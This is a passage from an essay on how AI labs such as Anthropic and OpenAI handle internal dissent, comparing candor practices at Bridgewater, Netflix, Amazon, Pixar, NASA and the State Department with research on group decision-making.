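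Sometimes a critic has already left by the time leaders give staff a reasoned answer to argue with. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in 2025 amid complaints, first reported by Wired, that the company had grown more "guarded" about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that at least two people on the economic research team quit. After Cunningham's departure, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in an internal Slack message that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects, but that people expect a company that puts AI into the world to "take agency for the outcomes", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had expanded its economic research.

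Other decisions happen too quickly for anyone to object. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he worries about making some critical choice in two minutes, from a half-page memo someone has just brought into his office, on a day with 30 other decisions. A notebook channel can't help if nobody outside the room knows about the choice. Writing down such decisions the same day would at least let people object while the company can still reverse them.

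### Long memos and the range of acceptable views

The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that Amodei's writing and talks have established "a constellation of beliefs" that people at Anthropic treat as obvious, urgent and righteous. According to extracts on Slashdot, these include the beliefs that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States needs to limit China's AI development, and that Claude may be conscious. *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of the same article in Znews, reports that one job applicant said the company had asked candidates to read Amodei's essays before an interview about culture. It also reports that some outsiders who had talks with the company noticed that staff often repeated his positions.

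Avasare described a similar process approvingly. He called notebooks a way for leaders to "scale your beliefs and views" across a fast-growing organization. He had recently posted about the importance of being comfortable leaving money on the table, so that new engineers on his team would see how Anthropic differed from their earlier employers. Without this, he said, the company's strategy could drift as so many people joined. People at the company and independent reporters therefore agree that leaders use these channels to spread their views, but disagree about whether that is a problem.

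Regular explanations of a leader's views can be useful. A dissenter who has read exactly what Amodei thinks can answer his argument instead of guessing at it. Newcomers who had never heard that safety should sometimes cost the company money might not object if it stopped doing so. But a leader who states his view first, at length and every two weeks may hear fewer alternatives, as in Flowers's experiment. He also makes some objections look like ignorance. Amodei said on the podcast that everyone at Anthropic agrees on the mission and debates how best to accomplish it. Someone who doubts that building ever more powerful models serves the mission at all may not know whether that doubt counts as part of the debate.

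AI assistants could make this effect stronger. Avasare agreed with his interviewer that notebook posts give Claude context, and said some of the company's onboarding documents carry a warning not to edit them without asking a named person, because Claude uses them as key references. A newcomer who asks Claude how a team thinks about a question may therefore get the leaders' answer and never learn that senior colleagues disagreed. Linking each of these documents to the objections people have made to it would help.

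A leader can also ask staff for their views before stating a position. If Amodei is deciding whether to delay a release, he can post the question and the evidence on Monday, collect written views until Thursday, and publish his own on Friday. If he has already decided, he can end his memo with the best objection he has heard and the result that would change his mind.

Amodei argues readily with staff but may be less open to views from outside the company. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile by the technology news site The Information, reports that he rarely listens to people outside his inner circle. When a director suggested a campaign to improve the company's image, he immediately rejected the idea. Some investors complained that he wouldn't listen even to experienced figures in the industry. These investors have money at stake, though, and may simply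 want a different strategy.

### Speaking in front of thousands

The more people attend a meeting, the less chance each has to speak. Suppose each of Amodei's fortnightly talks leaves half an hour for questions and each question takes three minutes. That allows ten questions per talk, or 260 a year. When Anthropic had 85 people, each could have asked about three questions a year, but at 5,300, each could ask about one every 20 years.

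The people who speak up in all-staff meetings are unlikely to be typical of the staff. Anyone who thinks she needs solid data before raising a concern is unlikely to speak without it there. Slack removes the time limit, but when a junior researcher posts a half-formed doubt in the chief executive's notebook, everyone who may later decide her promotion can see it, and it stays there for years. Written debate also favors people who argue quickly and well. Ivan Vendrov, who thought he couldn't win any of the arguments at Anthropic, would have gained little from a larger audience.

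Organizers can collect anonymous questions in advance and draw some of them at random, so that the most popular questions don't take all the time. They can reserve a few places for people in their first two years. A respected senior colleague can ask the first critical question, playing the role of the ally who helped Asch's subjects resist the majority. Leaders can also meet ten junior staff at a time without their managers. Even one meeting a week would reach 520 people a year, twice as many as could ask a question at the talks.

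### Leaks and closed channels

In March 2026, weeks after Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he could be unfiltered with his staff, The Information published a memo he had written to them. The 1,600-word memo had gone to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon mostly "safety theater" and complained that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic for not offering "dictator-style praise". Albergotti reported that the memo infuriated the administration, which was then threatening to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day Amodei apologized and said the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views".

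Albergotti thought such a memo would "no doubt leak", and a leak does become more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of passing a memo to a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 8% with 85 recipients, 86% with 2,000 and over 99% with 5,300. A leader who understands this will start to write for the public even when addressing only staff. The leak did not end the practice, since the Post still described both the memos and the talks in November. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Amodei has become more careful in them.

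Anthropic has also tried to deter leaks. According to Znews, a former employee told the Post that the company had investigated the disclosure of Amodei's views on funding from the Middle East and dismissed the person it identified as the source. Anthropic declined to comment on the investigation. Dismissing a leaker may help leaders stay open with everyone else. But staff who don't know exactly what the person did may conclude that disagreeing about funding is dangerous. A company that dismisses a leaker should therefore tell staff plainly that the leak was the reason.

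Security can also close off argument. While still at OpenAI, Amodei made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private at a time when the company encouraged people to share their research, according to 凤凰网. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed colleagues printed copies. His former colleague Geoffrey Irving told the Post that Amodei feared some research ideas could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

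That fear is reasonable, but with fewer readers, fewer people might notice a mistake. Suppose each reader of a project plan has a 1% chance of spotting a serious flaw. The chance that somebody spots it is 95% with 300 readers and 11% with 12. Adding three specialists from outside the team to the group of 12, each with a 20% chance, raises its chance to 55%. The calculation assumes that readers think independently, which overstates the large group's chance more than the small group's. A closed project can therefore recover much of what it loses by admitting a few well-chosen critics, who must be free to take an objection to someone above the project's lead.

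### Answering a written objection

In a written objection, a staff member needs to name the decision and explain in a few sentences what seems wrong with it. She shouldn't have to prove her case or propose an alternative. She posts the objection where everyone who can read the decision can see it. If she would rather not sign it, a colleague can post it for her.

The person who made the decision, not the writer's manager, must answer the objection. If the objection concerns that person's conduct, the next person up answers instead. A reasonable deadline is ten working days, or the day before the decision takes effect if that comes sooner. If the deadline passes without an answer, a coordinator sends the objection one level higher, so the writer never has to escalate it herself. Whoever answers must change the decision, keep it and give a reason, or name the missing evidence and a date for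 getting it.

The coordinator records the outcome in a log that the same readers can open. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model on 20 May |
| Objection, 4 May | The sabotage test covered only short tasks |
| Who must answer | Head of safety testing |
| Deadline | 18 May |
| Answer, 14 May | Decision changed: the team will test long tasks first, and the release moves to 3 June |
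| Follow-up, 2 June | Long-task results added, with a link |

The follow-up line guards against the problem Kokotajlo described, where a leader accepts the argument and then does little. A project closed for security can keep its log inside the project and give one outside reader access.

A large company can answer every staff objection if many people share the work. Suppose 2% of a company's 5,300 employees each file one objection a quarter, and each objection takes two hours to answer. A chief executive who answered all 106 would spend 212 hours on them, or 41% of the quarter's working hours. Twenty decision-makers sharing the work would spend about 11 hours each. At an institute of 25 people, the director can give most answers aloud at a weekly meeting, as long as someone writes them down.

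After a year, staff can also use the log to check whether objections ever change decisions. Suppose at least one objection in 20 deserves to change a decision. If leaders judged objections fairly, the chance that none of 100 would succeed is under 1%, so a company with that record should suspect that its leaders aren't listening. With only 20 objections the chance could be as high as 36%, so a small institute would need several years of entries before drawing the same conclusion. Whoever reads the log should also check which objections succeeded, because a leader might accept many about minor matters, such as the office seating plan, but none about release dates.

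## Borrowing from companies that require candor

Anthropic's notebooks and a log of written objections let staff disagree, but nobody has to use them. A few well-known companies treat silence as a failure to do one's job. This gives nervous employees some protection, since they can tell an offended boss that they were only following the rules. It also gives the company a reason to watch who speaks and how well, which can make people more cautious.

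### Tapes, logs and dots at Bridgewater

Bridgewater Associates, long the world's largest hedge fund, has gone furthest in requiring candor. Ray Dalio founded it in 1975 and ran it until 2022 on a philosophy he called radical transparency. One of its principles is that nobody has the right to hold a critical opinion without speaking up.

Under Dalio, Bridgewater recorded most meetings and let employees listen to the tapes. In a 2016 statement printed in *Read the World Largest Hedge Fund's Response to Claims of Harassment* (Shen, 2016), the firm said it did this because people should hear discussions for themselves "rather than through the spin of others". Bridgewater also banned gossip. A former intern told Fortune (2024) that when she got a full-time offer, her manager sent her the tape of the managers deliberating about her.

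Bridgewater staff recorded problems and mistakes in an "issue log" that their colleagues could read. In his 2017 book *Principles*, Dalio traced the log to a trader who forgot to place a client's order, which cost the firm several hundred thousand dollars. Dalio kept him on and made it a rule that mistakes were acceptable but failing to log them was not. Under that rule, hiding a mistake was riskier than admitting it. Although the firm prized openness, it also had an anonymous complaint line for sensitive matters and a confidential team outside the management chain.

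The most unusual tool was the Dot Collector, an app in which people in a meeting rated each other as they talked. Each rating was a "dot", and an employee's dots fed into a "baseball card" of strengths and weaknesses. According to FA Magazine, staff had to rate one another about 15 times a week, each time on one of about 75 attributes, such as "Willing to Touch the Nerve". The average person would therefore receive roughly 750 ratings a year but only about ten per attribute, few enough that one hostile colleague could skew the score.

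Employees could also give dots, or ratings, to their superiors. Dalio told a TED audience in 2017 that a 24-year-old recent graduate had given him 3 out of 10 for how he balanced open-mindedness and assertiveness in a meeting. He chose the example himself, so it shows that junior staff could criticize him but not how often they did.

### Votes weighted by believability

Bridgewater also used people's records to decide how much their votes counted. Dalio's website, Principles, defines the most believable people as those who have repeatedly succeeded at the thing in question and can logically explain their conclusions. The Dot Collector showed two results for each vote, one counting everyone equally and one weighted by believability. If the two results agreed, the group moved on. Otherwise, people tried to resolve the disagreement, and if they couldn't, the weighted result usually stood.

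Suppose two experienced people, each with a weight of 3, vote to release a model, and three newcomers, each with a weight of 1, vote against. The motion fails 2 to 3 if every vote counts equally, but passes 6 to 3 if the votes are weighted.

This rewards a good record, and it can be justified mathematically. For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand and everyone judges independently, the best weight for a person who is right with probability p is proportional to

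ln(p / (1 − p))

Weights of 3 and 1 are therefore ideal if the two experienced people are each right 77% of the time and the newcomers 60%. Even then, weighting improves the group's accuracy by less than three percentage points.

| | Right, by heads | Right, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| The experienced pair judge independently | 80% | 82% |
| The experienced pair always agree | 77% | 77% |

The gain disappears if the experienced pair make all the same errors, perhaps because they trained together. They then supply only one opinion, which should have a weight of 3, but the system gives it a weight of 6.

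Newcomers have no influence on a weighted vote unless the experienced pair disagree. It would take seven newcomers to outvote the pair, however good the newcomers' evidence was. One of those newcomers may have run the safety test and be the only person in the room who has seen the raw results. Once newcomers notice that their votes never change anything, they have little reason to form a careful opinion.

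Weighting people's opinions also requires a track record for each person. An organization would need to score nearly 60 questions per person to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, someone who is right 77% of the time from someone who is right 60% of the time. An investment firm finds out within months whether many of its predictions were right, but a lab might never learn whether a model it held back would have caused a disaster.

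The person responsible for a decision could sometimes overrule the weighted vote, but Principles' *Use believability weighting as a tool* warns that they do so "only at their peril". Dalio wrote that he never decided against the weighted vote in 40 years. That is hard to interpret without knowing his weight, because a founder with a weight of 10 would outvote nine colleagues with a weight of 1 each.

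### Two accounts of Bridgewater

The best-known favorable study is *An Everyone Culture*, by the Harvard researchers Kegan and Lahey (2016). It examines three companies that try to develop their employees through constant feedback: Bridgewater, the technology company Next Jump, and Decurion, which owned the ArcLight cinemas. getAbstract's summary quotes the book's claim that this culture caused the companies' success, and criticizes the book's "boosterism".

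Three successful companies can't support that claim, because the book doesn't show how many others tried the same thing and failed. ArcLight's revenues grew by 72% between 2009 and 2013, but in 2021 its owner announced that the cinemas would not reopen after the pandemic. We can't judge the culture by either the growth or the closure.

Rob Copeland, a New York Times reporter, gives a much harsher account in his book *The Fund*. An excerpt, *Billionaire Ray Dalio's firing of a future Fortune 500 CEO revealed* (Copeland, 2023), describes several groups that Dalio set up in 2015 to monitor his staff. The members of one, the Politburo, were mostly in their twenties and thirties. They walked into meetings uninvited or listened to the recordings afterwards, and rated their colleagues. According to Copeland, they "caught, and squelched, dissent before it reached Dalio's desk".

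Copeland wrote that later that year Larry Culp, a senior adviser who went on to run General Electric, told Dalio that too many people spent all day listening to tapes to catch others out. Culp recommended cutting the system back and putting one person in charge of it. Dalio replied that Culp was "not conceptual enough" and fired him on the spot. Culp has never publicly confirmed that he worked at Bridgewater, but if the account is accurate, anyone who heard about it would have learned that it was safe to criticize colleagues but not the system.

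The New York Times reported in 2016, based on legal complaints and interviews with seven former employees, that Bridgewater was a "cauldron of fear and intimidation". It described a video of a manager breaking down in tears as Dalio and other executives confronted her. Former employees who have complained about a company are more likely than others to have had a bad time there, but Bridgewater itself once chose to show the video to new hires.

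Bridgewater has rejected these accounts. In 2016 it replied that employees "overwhelmingly treasure" its culture and that, when asked whether the culture was key to the firm's success, they rated their agreement at an average of 4.4 out of 5. A person could agree with that and still be afraid to contradict Dalio. In 2023, Bridgewater called *The Fund* "false and misleading" and pointed out that a third of its more than 1,200 employees had stayed for at least a decade. In *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates*, Dalio added that Copeland had once applied for a job at the firm and been rejected, and that the book contained made-up dialogue. In *Speaking at a Fortune event, Ray Dalio publicly addresses the bombshell book*, Mathews (2023) noted that Dalio didn't mention the book's extensive on-the-record sourcing, which included some of Bridgewater's most senior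 associates.

High early turnover could explain why the two sides reached such different conclusions. By Dalio's own figures, reported by FA Magazine, 21% of new employees left in their first year and another 10% in the next, but only 3% in the fifth. Chief Investment Officer's *Dalio* reports that a third of new hires lasted less than a year. People who disliked the culture probably left early, so later surveys reached mostly those who could bear it.

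Still, Dalio's figures imply that about 70% of new hires remained at Bridgewater after two years, which is between the retention rates SignalFire found at OpenAI and Anthropic. The methods and periods differ, but turnover was evidently not far outside the range for AI labs.

The principles Bridgewater revised after Dalio's departure are some of the best evidence that criticism had trouble moving upward. The firm now holds that it is "most critical" for feedback to flow from people with less power to people with more, because it meets more obstacles in that direction. Leaders must also check whether honest feedback is reaching them and find out why if it isn't. Dalio's successor, Nir Bar Dea, dropped the baseball cards, according to FA Magazine. It is not publicly known whether the dots remain.

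The change has not ended complaints. In a February 2024 court petition, two veteran employees alleged that Bridgewater had dismissed them partly in retaliation for criticizing its poor performance. Bridgewater replied that it could not justify one man's high pay when it needed to make cuts, and that the other had turned down several positions.

Investment returns also don't show which culture worked better. Bridgewater's flagship fund lost more than 4% over the four years to early 2024, while comparable funds gained almost 24%. It had standout returns in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater turnaround delivers for investors as some equity owners reassess stakes*. By then, Bar Dea had also shrunk the fund and overhauled its strategy, so the difference in returns can't be attributed to culture alone.

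Until 2020, few people at Bridgewater could see its whole investment model, and employees needed Dalio's approval to change it. When the firm showed the model to more of its senior staff, they could more easily spot what was missing. For years, Bridgewater had let everyone hear criticism of an employee but had shown very few people its most important work. An AI lab would do better to open its test results to more people before it opens its performance reviews.

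### Netflix and Qwikster

Netflix learned in 2011 that a record of success can silence people. In July, its chief executive, Reed Hastings, raised prices for customers who wanted both streaming and DVDs by mail. In September, he announced that he would split off the DVD service into a separate business called Qwikster, so those customers would need two accounts. He dropped the plan within a month. Netflix lost about 800,000 American subscribers that quarter, and its share price fell by more than 75% over several months.

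In *No Rules Rules* (2020), Hastings and the business professor Erin Meyer wrote that dozens of managers told him afterwards that they had had doubts. Some had kept quiet because he had been right so often before. In effect, they had applied their own believability weighting and counted only his opinion.

Netflix now expects anyone with a big idea to "farm for dissent". The proposer circulates a document and asks colleagues to rate the idea from −10 to +10, with reasons. One person, the "informed captain", then decides, without needing a majority. Hastings and Meyer describe failing to voice disagreement as disloyal to the company. Giving a rating is easier than making a speech, and a −3 lets someone register a doubt she couldn't yet defend in an argument. But if colleagues can see each other's ratings as they come in, those who answer late face the same pressure to conform as Asch's subjects.

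Netflix also uses the "keeper test". Managers ask themselves whether they would fight to keep each employee if that person wanted to leave, and dismiss those they wouldn't fight for, with generous severance pay. Hastings and Meyer advise worried employees to ask their managers directly how hard they would fight to keep them. In 2018, the Wall Street Journal interviewed more than 70 current and former employees and reported that some managers felt pressure to fire people to avoid looking soft. The test may keep standards high, but managers are less likely to fight for someone whose objections keep delaying their projects. Netflix therefore requires dissent while making dissenters easier to dismiss, and outsiders can't tell which has the stronger effect on candor.

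### Intel and Amazon

Intel, the chip maker, taught its staff "constructive confrontation", which meant attacking a problem openly and at once without attacking the person responsible for it. Andy Grove, who later became chief executive, explained why in *High Output Management* (1983). In a fast-moving industry, he wrote, recent graduates often know the technology best while older managers hold the authority, and a good decision needs both. He wanted free discussion followed by a clear decision that everyone would support, whether or not they agreed with it.

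Grove's reasoning is a reason not to give newcomers' views little weight, and it also applies to AI labs, where a new researcher may understand the latest models better than her director. But confrontation at Intel couldn't correct a judgment that the company's experts shared. In 1994 Intel's engineers found a flaw that made its Pentium chip get some divisions wrong. The company judged that the flaw would almost never affect ordinary users and did not announce it. A mathematics professor found it independently that year, and after a public outcry Intel replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million.

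Amazon has a similar rule, "disagree and commit". Its leadership principles oblige leaders to challenge decisions they disagree with, even when that is uncomfortable, and to commit fully once a decision is made. In a letter to shareholders published in 2017, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, described following the rule himself. He doubted that a proposed show from Amazon's studio was worth making, but his team disagreed, so he told them to go ahead and gave them his full support.

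It's easier for a chief executive to give way to his team than for a junior employee to challenge him. Under Bezos's rule, "disagree and commit", most staff are ordered to commit but not to disagree. Committing also keeps a team from arguing forever, which suits the reversible decisions that Bezos wanted people to make quickly. The year before, he had called these decisions "two-way doors" and irreversible ones "one-way doors". Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a one-way door because nobody can recall the copies.

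Amazon's experience also shows how staff can misuse a feedback tool. In 2015 the New York Times reported that employees could use one to send management praise or criticism of colleagues, and that some workers described quiet pacts to criticize the same person at once. Bezos told staff that the article did not describe the Amazon he knew. Such pacts would be even more damaging if colleagues' ratings also determined how much each person's vote counted.

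### Pixar's Braintrust

At the animation studio Pixar, the director of a film shows an unfinished version every few months to the Braintrust, a group of experienced directors and writers. The group says frankly what isn't working but has no power to make the director follow its advice. Ed Catmull, Pixar's co-founder, argued that this makes it easier for both sides to be frank, because the director doesn't have to resist instructions and the critics don't have to offer a solution.

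Pixar partly tested, by accident, whether feedback groups work better without authority. Catmull recalled in the Harvard Business Review in 2008 that when the studio set up groups like its Braintrust for technical staff, they didn't work at first. He decided this was because he had given them some authority. When he told them they were only peers giving each other feedback, the meetings improved dramatically. This is one executive's recollection of a change that nobody measured, but it concerns engineers, who are closer to AI researchers than film directors are. Catmull also asked Steve Jobs, who owned most of the company, to stay away from Braintrust meetings because his presence would make it harder to be candid.

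Growth weakened candor even at Pixar. In *Creativity, Inc.* (2014), Catmull described how people grew more hesitant to speak up as the studio became larger and more successful. In March 2013 the studio stopped work for a day so that about a thousand employees could discuss what to fix. Its candor about films also didn't extend to the conduct of the people who made them. John Lasseter, a central member of the Braintrust, took leave in 2017 and apologized to anyone who had received an unwanted hug or other gesture from him. He left the company the following year.

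### When feedback lowers performance

All five companies assume that honest criticism makes people better at their work. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi tested this in a 1996 meta-analysis, *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, which pooled 607 effects from experiments with 23,663 observations. A typical person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of cases, and Kluger and DeNisi showed that chance alone couldn't explain this.

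The effect of feedback seemed to depend on where it directed people's attention. It helped more when it kept people focused on the task, for example by showing them the correct solution or how much they had improved since the last attempt, and less when discouragement or praise made them think about themselves. Whether the feedback was positive or negative made little difference.

A criticism such as "Your test covered only short tasks" keeps a researcher's attention on the test, while a public 3 out of 10 for open-mindedness makes her think about her reputation. On this evidence, Bridgewater's issue log is more promising than its dots, and Pixar's notes on a film are more promising than Netflix's keeper test. But the experiments measured how well people did a task, often a simple one in a laboratory, not whether being criticized made them less willing to report bad news.

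### What a safety organization could borrow

A log of mistakes is the easiest of these practices to transfer. A lab can use one to record failed tests and errors in running tests, provided that it penalizes people for hiding mistakes but not for logging them. Managers also should not reward teams for having few entries, since the better hospital units in Edmondson's study reported more errors. The lab can restrict entries with dangerous details to people who already have access to the project.

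Recordings make sense for a few important meetings, such as those where a lab decides whether to release a model. An executive who wasn't there could hear an objection in the objector's own words instead of a manager's summary. Recording everything would discourage people from voicing half-formed doubts, and a leaked tape does more harm than a leaked summary. Even Dalio has warned that transparency can lead people who can't weigh all the information to draw the wrong conclusions, according to Mint's *Quote of the day by Ray Dalio*.

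Weighted votes work best as a second opinion on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a method will pass a test by June. They're a poor way to decide whether something is safe. Suppose a lab will release a model only if the chance of serious harm is below 1%. Two experienced people, whose votes count triple, put it at 0.5%, and three newcomers put it at 5%. The motion to release passes, 6 to 3, even though the weighted average of their estimates is 2%, twice the limit. The vote doesn't record how worried each person is, so the lab should collect the estimates and find out what the newcomers have seen.

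Farming for dissent would work for strategy as well as releases if the organizer hid the answers until everyone had replied. It has more effect when the decision-maker must respond to the lowest scores. The later techniques, assigning a devil's advocate or imagining in advance that a plan has failed, can raise objections that nobody yet holds.

A Braintrust suits a failing research project. Three or four researchers from other teams could read the raw results every two months and tell the project's lead what they doubt, while someone else decides on funding. The group would be too weak to handle a failed safety test because the lead could ignore its advice, which is acceptable when the risk is a bad film but not when a model could harm other people. Reviewers of a failed safety test therefore need a direct route to someone who can stop the release.

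"Disagree and commit" also needs limits. A researcher can help carry out a strategy she argued against, but she should never have to withdraw her objection from the record or stay quiet about new evidence. The principle also can't apply when a manager decides to break a promise to the public, because that decision doesn't release the organization from the promise.

Safety organizations should probably not adopt live ratings of people or the keeper test. In a team of eight, everyone can guess who gave a particular rating. The field is also small enough for a bad rating to follow someone to their next job. And a lab that drives out the 30% of people who can't stand public criticism may lose some of its best observers.

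All of this is judgment, because writers chose these companies after they had succeeded and no one has run a controlled comparison of candor policies. A large lab could run one by introducing a mistake log in a random 100 of its 200 teams and having an outsider check how many of ten known mistakes each of the 200 teams had reported. If teams normally report 40% of their mistakes, with a standard deviation of 20 points between teams, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% in the teams with logs.

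## Building dissent into decisions

People willing to speak can still leave out the most important facts because they don't know which ones the others lack. Six people in a release meeting can all give their honest opinions and still choose an option that none of them would pick after seeing all the evidence.

### Hidden profiles

In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three candidates. One candidate was clearly the best, with eight good points against four for each rival. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member read all four of the candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, with a different two for each member. The four members together still had all the information, yet only 18% of these groups chose the best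 candidate.

Researchers call a decision a hidden profile when a group can find the right answer only by combining facts that each member holds alone. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups where everyone had all the information. They talked far more about what everybody already knew than about what only one member knew. It made no difference whether they met in person or by computer, so moving a discussion to Slack probably won't help.

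Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person has a probability p of mentioning a fact he knows, a fact that n people know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it in a meeting, a fact known to all six people there comes up 88% of the time, and a fact known to only one of them comes up 30% of the time. The second fact can go unheard even if nobody is hiding anything.

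Groups make worse decisions when their members agree before the meeting. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave a hidden-profile task to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member was wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensely.

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately divided the facts to mislead people, and nobody knows how often facts end up divided that way by chance at work. But in an AI lab, the person who reads a model's transcripts, the person who guards the monitoring logs and the person who prepares the training data each see evidence that the others don't.

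### Evidence first, estimates second

Having people write down estimates before a discussion keeps their judgments independent, but an estimate doesn't include the facts behind it and can even distract from them. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who first learned their colleagues' preferences paid less attention to the evidence that followed and made worse decisions. An organizer should therefore ask each person, "What have you seen that the others may not have?", circulate the answers, and only then show the estimates.

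Some evidence suggests that anonymous written rounds improve accuracy. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies of the Delphi method, which uses such rounds. In five studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that talked; in one they were less accurate, and in two they tied. Delphi groups also beat the average of first estimates in twelve of sixteen studies. Most of these studies used questions with a known answer, which a release decision rarely has.

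### Premortems

In a premortem, the leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until none are left. Someone with a real doubt can voice it without seeming disloyal, since everyone has to name a cause of failure.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who developed the premortem, wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which did not show this. The researchers asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was certain and whether it was set in the past or the future. People wrote longer explanations, with more concrete reasons, when the event was certain.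 Setting it in the past made little difference. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were correct or test whether teams that ran a premortem made better decisions.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran an experiment closer to practice, in which 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or writing an ordinary critique did. Lower confidence helps only if people were too confident to begin with. A lab can still spare twenty minutes for a premortem, provided it treats the reasons people give for the failure as things to check and not as a measure of risk. The 1989 evidence suggests that the leader should say the plan has failed, not that it might.

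### Devil's advocates and authentic dissent

Leaders who hear no objections sometimes assign someone to make them. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared authentic dissent with three versions of the devil's advocate. Groups produced more and better solutions with an authentic dissenter than with a devil's advocate, even one they knew believed the assigned position. This suggests that the assigned role itself weakens the argument. The others can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they have less reason to re-examine their own views. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

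An assigned critic is still better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But a lab should first look for someone who already has doubts. The chair can usually identify that person from the written estimates, and can let them speak first and at length. If nobody has doubts, the chair can give the raw results to a researcher from another team and ask what they conclude, without assigning them a side.

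### NASA after Columbia

All of these methods depend on a chair who wants to hear objections. An organization can also give objectors a formal position independent of the chair. Investigators called for one at NASA after the agency lost a second space shuttle, 17 years after Challenger.

During Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of foam struck its left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit but never got any. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it. On February 1, the shuttle broke apart on its way back, killing its crew of seven.

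The board that investigated the accident found that the people responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set up such an authority and soon reorganized it so that engineering, safety and medical staff could take a formal dissent up a chain of command separate from the project's, as far as the head of the agency.

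NASA's structure for handling dissent faced a serious test in June 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching Discovery because foam might again break off and damage the shuttle. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained his reasons in public. Scolese and O'Connor put their objection on record but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Under this structure, the objection reached the person who made the decision, which had not happened with Challenger, but the objectors had no veto.

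It is hard to tell whether the authority made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a shuttle, but at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of that was about 68% anyway.

### The Dissent Channel

The US State Department has given its staff a right to disagree with policy since 1971. A diplomat can send a message through the Dissent Channel to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who must acknowledge it within two working days and normally answer within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals.

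The best-known dissent messages from American diplomats changed little. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a cable from 20 American officials protesting their government's silence about killings by Pakistan's army. The policy stayed the same, and the government recalled Blood. In 2016, 51 diplomats unsuccessfully urged strikes on the Syrian government. When about 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

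These cases may make the channel look worse than it is. Outsiders mostly learn of a cable when somebody leaks it, and people have less reason to leak one that succeeded. The department keeps most messages and replies confidential, so outsiders can't count the successes.

The deadlines are also long for an emergency. On July 13, 2021, 23 members of the embassy in Kabul warned in a cable that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary Antony Blinken later said that he had read and answered it. Kabul fell 33 days after the cable was sent, before the deadline of 30 working days for a reply would have passed. A lab that releases models every few weeks needs to answer dissent within days.

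### Decision rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an objector a veto. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, organizes its decisions around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. The table gives the rules of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, as of April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so some of them may have changed.

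| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders |
| Who can object | Staff, when the company asks for feedback, and usually outside experts | Members of the group, and staff through the policy on raising concerns |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he names, after a recommendation from the group |
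| Who sees the objection | Both deciders, then the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's leaders. The board's safety committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse a decision |

Anthropic's rules are stronger on passing objections upward. Staff feedback goes to the two deciders along with the report, and then to the board and the trust, which is independent of management. So a manager can't quietly drop a written objection once it is in the file. But the board and the trust normally receive it only after the decision, and the procedure doesn't require the deciders to answer it. When Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report themselves.

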